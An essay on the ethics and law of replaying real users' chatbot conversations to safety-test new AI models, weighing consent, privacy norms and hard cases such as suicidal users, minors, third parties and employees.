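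Courts have differed on whether a company's interests can justify its use of personal data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' rights, especially if the user is a child. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts, accepting in a preliminary ruling that Meta had a legitimate interest in doing so. Neither case was about testing. Private chats are more sensitive than public posts, but replaying them in a test doesn't train a model on them.

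The law may become more permissive. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform, the Digital Omnibus, that would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, provided that people had an unconditional right to object. It would also allow some sensitive data to remain if the company had tried to remove it. The reform needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, and was still a proposal at the start of 2026.

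The United States has no comparable federal law. California's privacy act lets people limit the use of sensitive information, but King and colleagues explain that it doesn't prohibit companies from collecting personal data.

### Does safety testing need less consent than training?

Even if the law lets a developer replay conversations without consent, it may still be wrong not to ask. The argument that testing needs less consent than training can be set out like this:

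1. Safety testing protects users.
2. It doesn't alter anyone's service.
3. It reports only totals.
4. A use of people's data that protects them, changes nothing for them and reveals nothing about them needs less consent than other uses.

Therefore, safety testing needs less consent than training.

Safety testing protects users in general, but the nurse may have stopped using the chatbot before the next model comes out, so testing with her conversation mostly protects other people. That alone is a weak objection, because many people would accept making a small contribution to everyone's safety. A bigger problem is that replay has uses beyond safety. OpenAI notes that the method could simulate any property of a deployed model, so a developer could use the same conversations to find out which model keeps people chatting longest. A developer that justifies replay as protection should publish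 a list of the harms it tests for and ask users separately about other uses.

If replay alters no one's service, as claimed, it differs from the experiment behind the best-known dispute over research on users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook held back some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether this changed the mood of what they wrote, and it did, very slightly. When researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published the results in 2014, they treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. The journal then published an expression of concern about whether people had given informed consent and had a chance to opt out. Journalists also found that Facebook had added research to its policy only after the experiment.

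Much of the anger at Facebook's experiment was about manipulation. Replaying a message doesn't manipulate anyone, because the new reply never reaches the person who wrote the message. An A/B test of a new chatbot is much closer to what Facebook did. But critics also objected that accepting a long policy isn't informed consent, and that objection applies equally to replay.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended Facebook partly by arguing that the company was already deciding what people saw without knowing how it affected them. She said people often object to an experiment that compares two practices, even though they would accept either one if a company imposed it on everyone. Her argument is even stronger for replay, because the alternative is to release a model to hundreds of millions of people with less idea of how it will behave.

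A replay can still affect the service indirectly. If graders find that a candidate gives dangerous medical advice, the developer may make it more cautious, and the nurse may then get a less useful answer. The change applies to every user, so it is a weak reason to require her consent in particular. Consent matters more if the developer fixes a failure by training on the conversation that revealed it, because the developer then needs whatever consent training requires.

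Reporting only totals limits what the public can learn about the nurse, but a grader, and perhaps a reviewer, still reads what she wrote. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the nurse might mind. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Those norms cover who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it is passed on. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her epilepsy, but not to tell her employer.

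In a replay, the nurse's message goes to new recipients, who read it for a purpose other than answering her. On Nissenbaum's account, a departure from the usual norms counts against a practice but doesn't rule it out, because the new practice may serve the purposes of the setting better. Hospitals review patients' records to check the quality of care, often without asking each patient, and many patients would think less of a hospital that didn't do these reviews. A developer can make a similar case for replay. But hospital staff have a professional duty of confidentiality, and people have had decades to get used to medical audits. Chatbot users have no such settled expectations, so a developer has to tell them about replays before it can claim that they expect their messages to be replayed.

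The last premise, which links these facts to consent, is also open to question. A landlord who lets himself into a flat to test the smoke alarm may protect the tenant, leave everything as it was and tell nobody what he saw. Most tenants would still want notice and a chance to object, though few would insist on signing a form each time. Similarly, the argument seems to justify replaying people's conversations without opt-in consent, but not without telling them and letting them refuse.

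A better reason to treat testing and training differently is probably that training is harder to undo. A developer can delete a conversation used in a test and everything made from it, but a model trained on that conversation may retain its influence even if the developer deletes the text. A user who changes her mind can therefore withdraw from future tests more completely than from past training.

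### Four hard cases

Suppose a man tells a chatbot late at night that he is thinking of killing himself. The case for testing with messages like his is very strong, because a bad reply could cost a life and people in crisis write things that test writers don't anticipate. But he may have told nobody else, and he is in no state to think about data settings.

The next morning, he deletes the conversation. Under OpenAI's European policy, the company removes deleted conversations within 30 days, but if he allowed model improvement, it may keep a copy that it has already de-identified and separated from his account, so he may have deleted the conversation too late. A developer could give people a real chance to withdraw by waiting 30 days before sampling any conversation. The sample would be older, but that seems a small drawback, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts already relied on prefixes more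 than a month old.

Users can't consent on behalf of the third parties they write about. The nurse's conversation describes her manager, who agreed to nothing. Under the Anthropic policy that ConductAtlas compared, users are responsible for having the necessary permissions for whatever they enter. This makes the nurse responsible for getting her manager's permission, but she is unlikely to ask him before complaining about him. He can't object either, because he doesn't know that the conversation exists. Even the strictest opt-in for users wouldn't protect him. He depends entirely on how the developer handles the text, so it matters a great deal to him that the developer publishes only totals and never tries to identify him.

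Developers' practices on training with children's data differ widely. In May 2025, according to King and colleagues, Microsoft didn't train on data from signed-in users under 18, and Google trained on teenagers' data only if they opted in. Anthropic barred minors from using Claude but didn't require proof of age to open an account. OpenAI now lets parents decide whether conversations from a teenager's linked account can be used to improve its models. A parent's permission is a doubtful substitute for the child's own, especially if the conversation is about the parent.

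Leaving all children out would be simpler, but the developer would then know little about how its model treats some of its most vulnerable users. It could instead exclude children's data from training and test only on a smaller sample where both parent and child had agreed. That sample would still be biased, because a teenager who hides a chatbot friendship from his parents won't be in it. Tests with invented conversations may be better for such cases, even though they are less realistic.

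The fourth case is an employee whose coding sessions the employer replays. OpenAI has done this with its own staff, and Williams and colleagues say their rule about users who allow model improvement applies to every experiment except this one. An employer has a stronger claim to work done on its own systems than to a stranger's private chat. The sessions also help show whether an agent could do damage inside the company. But they may reveal that someone struggled with a simple task or complained about a colleague, and in a small team the code alone can show who wrote it.

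Asking employees for consent wouldn't help much, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. For this reason, European regulators generally doubt that consent at work is freely given. Employees would benefit more from advance notice and a firm rule that managers can't see the sessions or use them to judge performance. The same problem arises when a business customer agrees to share API data with OpenAI, because the organisation makes the choice, not the people whose words it shares.

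### Consent and a representative sample

Stricter consent would be fairer to the people in the sample, but it could make the sample less representative, because those who agree may use chatbots differently from those who don't. People in a crisis, for example, may be especially likely both to refuse and to be harmed by a bad reply. A developer that respects their refusal may then release a model that fails them. This is a reason to make agreeing easier and less risky, though it doesn't justify overriding a refusal.

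The most direct remedy is a separate setting for safety tests, so that users could allow replays but refuse training. Developers already offer finer choices than a single switch. Google has a separate control for audio, which is off by default, and OpenAI has one for complete coding environments in Codex. When Anthropic asked all its existing users about training, it could also have asked about testing. Some people who refuse training would probably accept testing, which would restore some of the missing traffic.

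A separate setting would also help with overfitting, because conversations from people who allow testing but not training would form a test set that the developer has promised never to train on. These people would be unusually cautious users, so the developer would still need other conversations to estimate overall rates. If a test revealed a serious failure, the developer would have to fix the model using other examples to keep its promise.

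In a donation scheme, people choose to give conversations for research, roughly as they did for WildChat. A thumbs-up click can work like a donation too, because it lets OpenAI train on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out, though many users may not realise this. Donors who pick individual conversations will leave out the embarrassing ones. A better scheme asks people to join, then samples from everything they write afterwards, much as the study of the mental health chatbot Ash did. Donations are most useful for groups missing from the main sample, such as business customers, whose employers could invite them to take part.

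An independent committee could decide when a developer may use conversations without asking each person. US rules for federally funded research on people already allow this, but only if the study involves no more than minimal risk, does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and would be impracticable if researchers had to get consent. Replaying ordinary chats probably meets the condition on risk. Impracticability is harder to show, since a developer can ask every user at any time. The developer would have to argue that asking would bias the sample too much for the test to work.

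These rules generally don't bind a company that studies its own users with its own money, which is one reason Facebook's experiment didn't get full ethical review. An AI developer would have to submit to a committee voluntarily. The committee would need access to the actual sampling rules and the power to stop a study, and some of its members should represent users. It could approve routine replays together and spend its time on the difficult ones, such as those that involve children or require people to read conversations about suicide.
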